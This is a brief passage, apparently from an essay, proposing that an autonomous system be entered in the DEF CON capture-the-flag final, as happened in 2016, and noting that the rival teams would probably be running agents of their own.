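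The direct test would be to give an autonomous system its own place in the DEF CON final, as the organisers did in 2016, but with correct data this time. The system would still not be competing against unaided people, because the other teams would almost certainly be running agents of their own.
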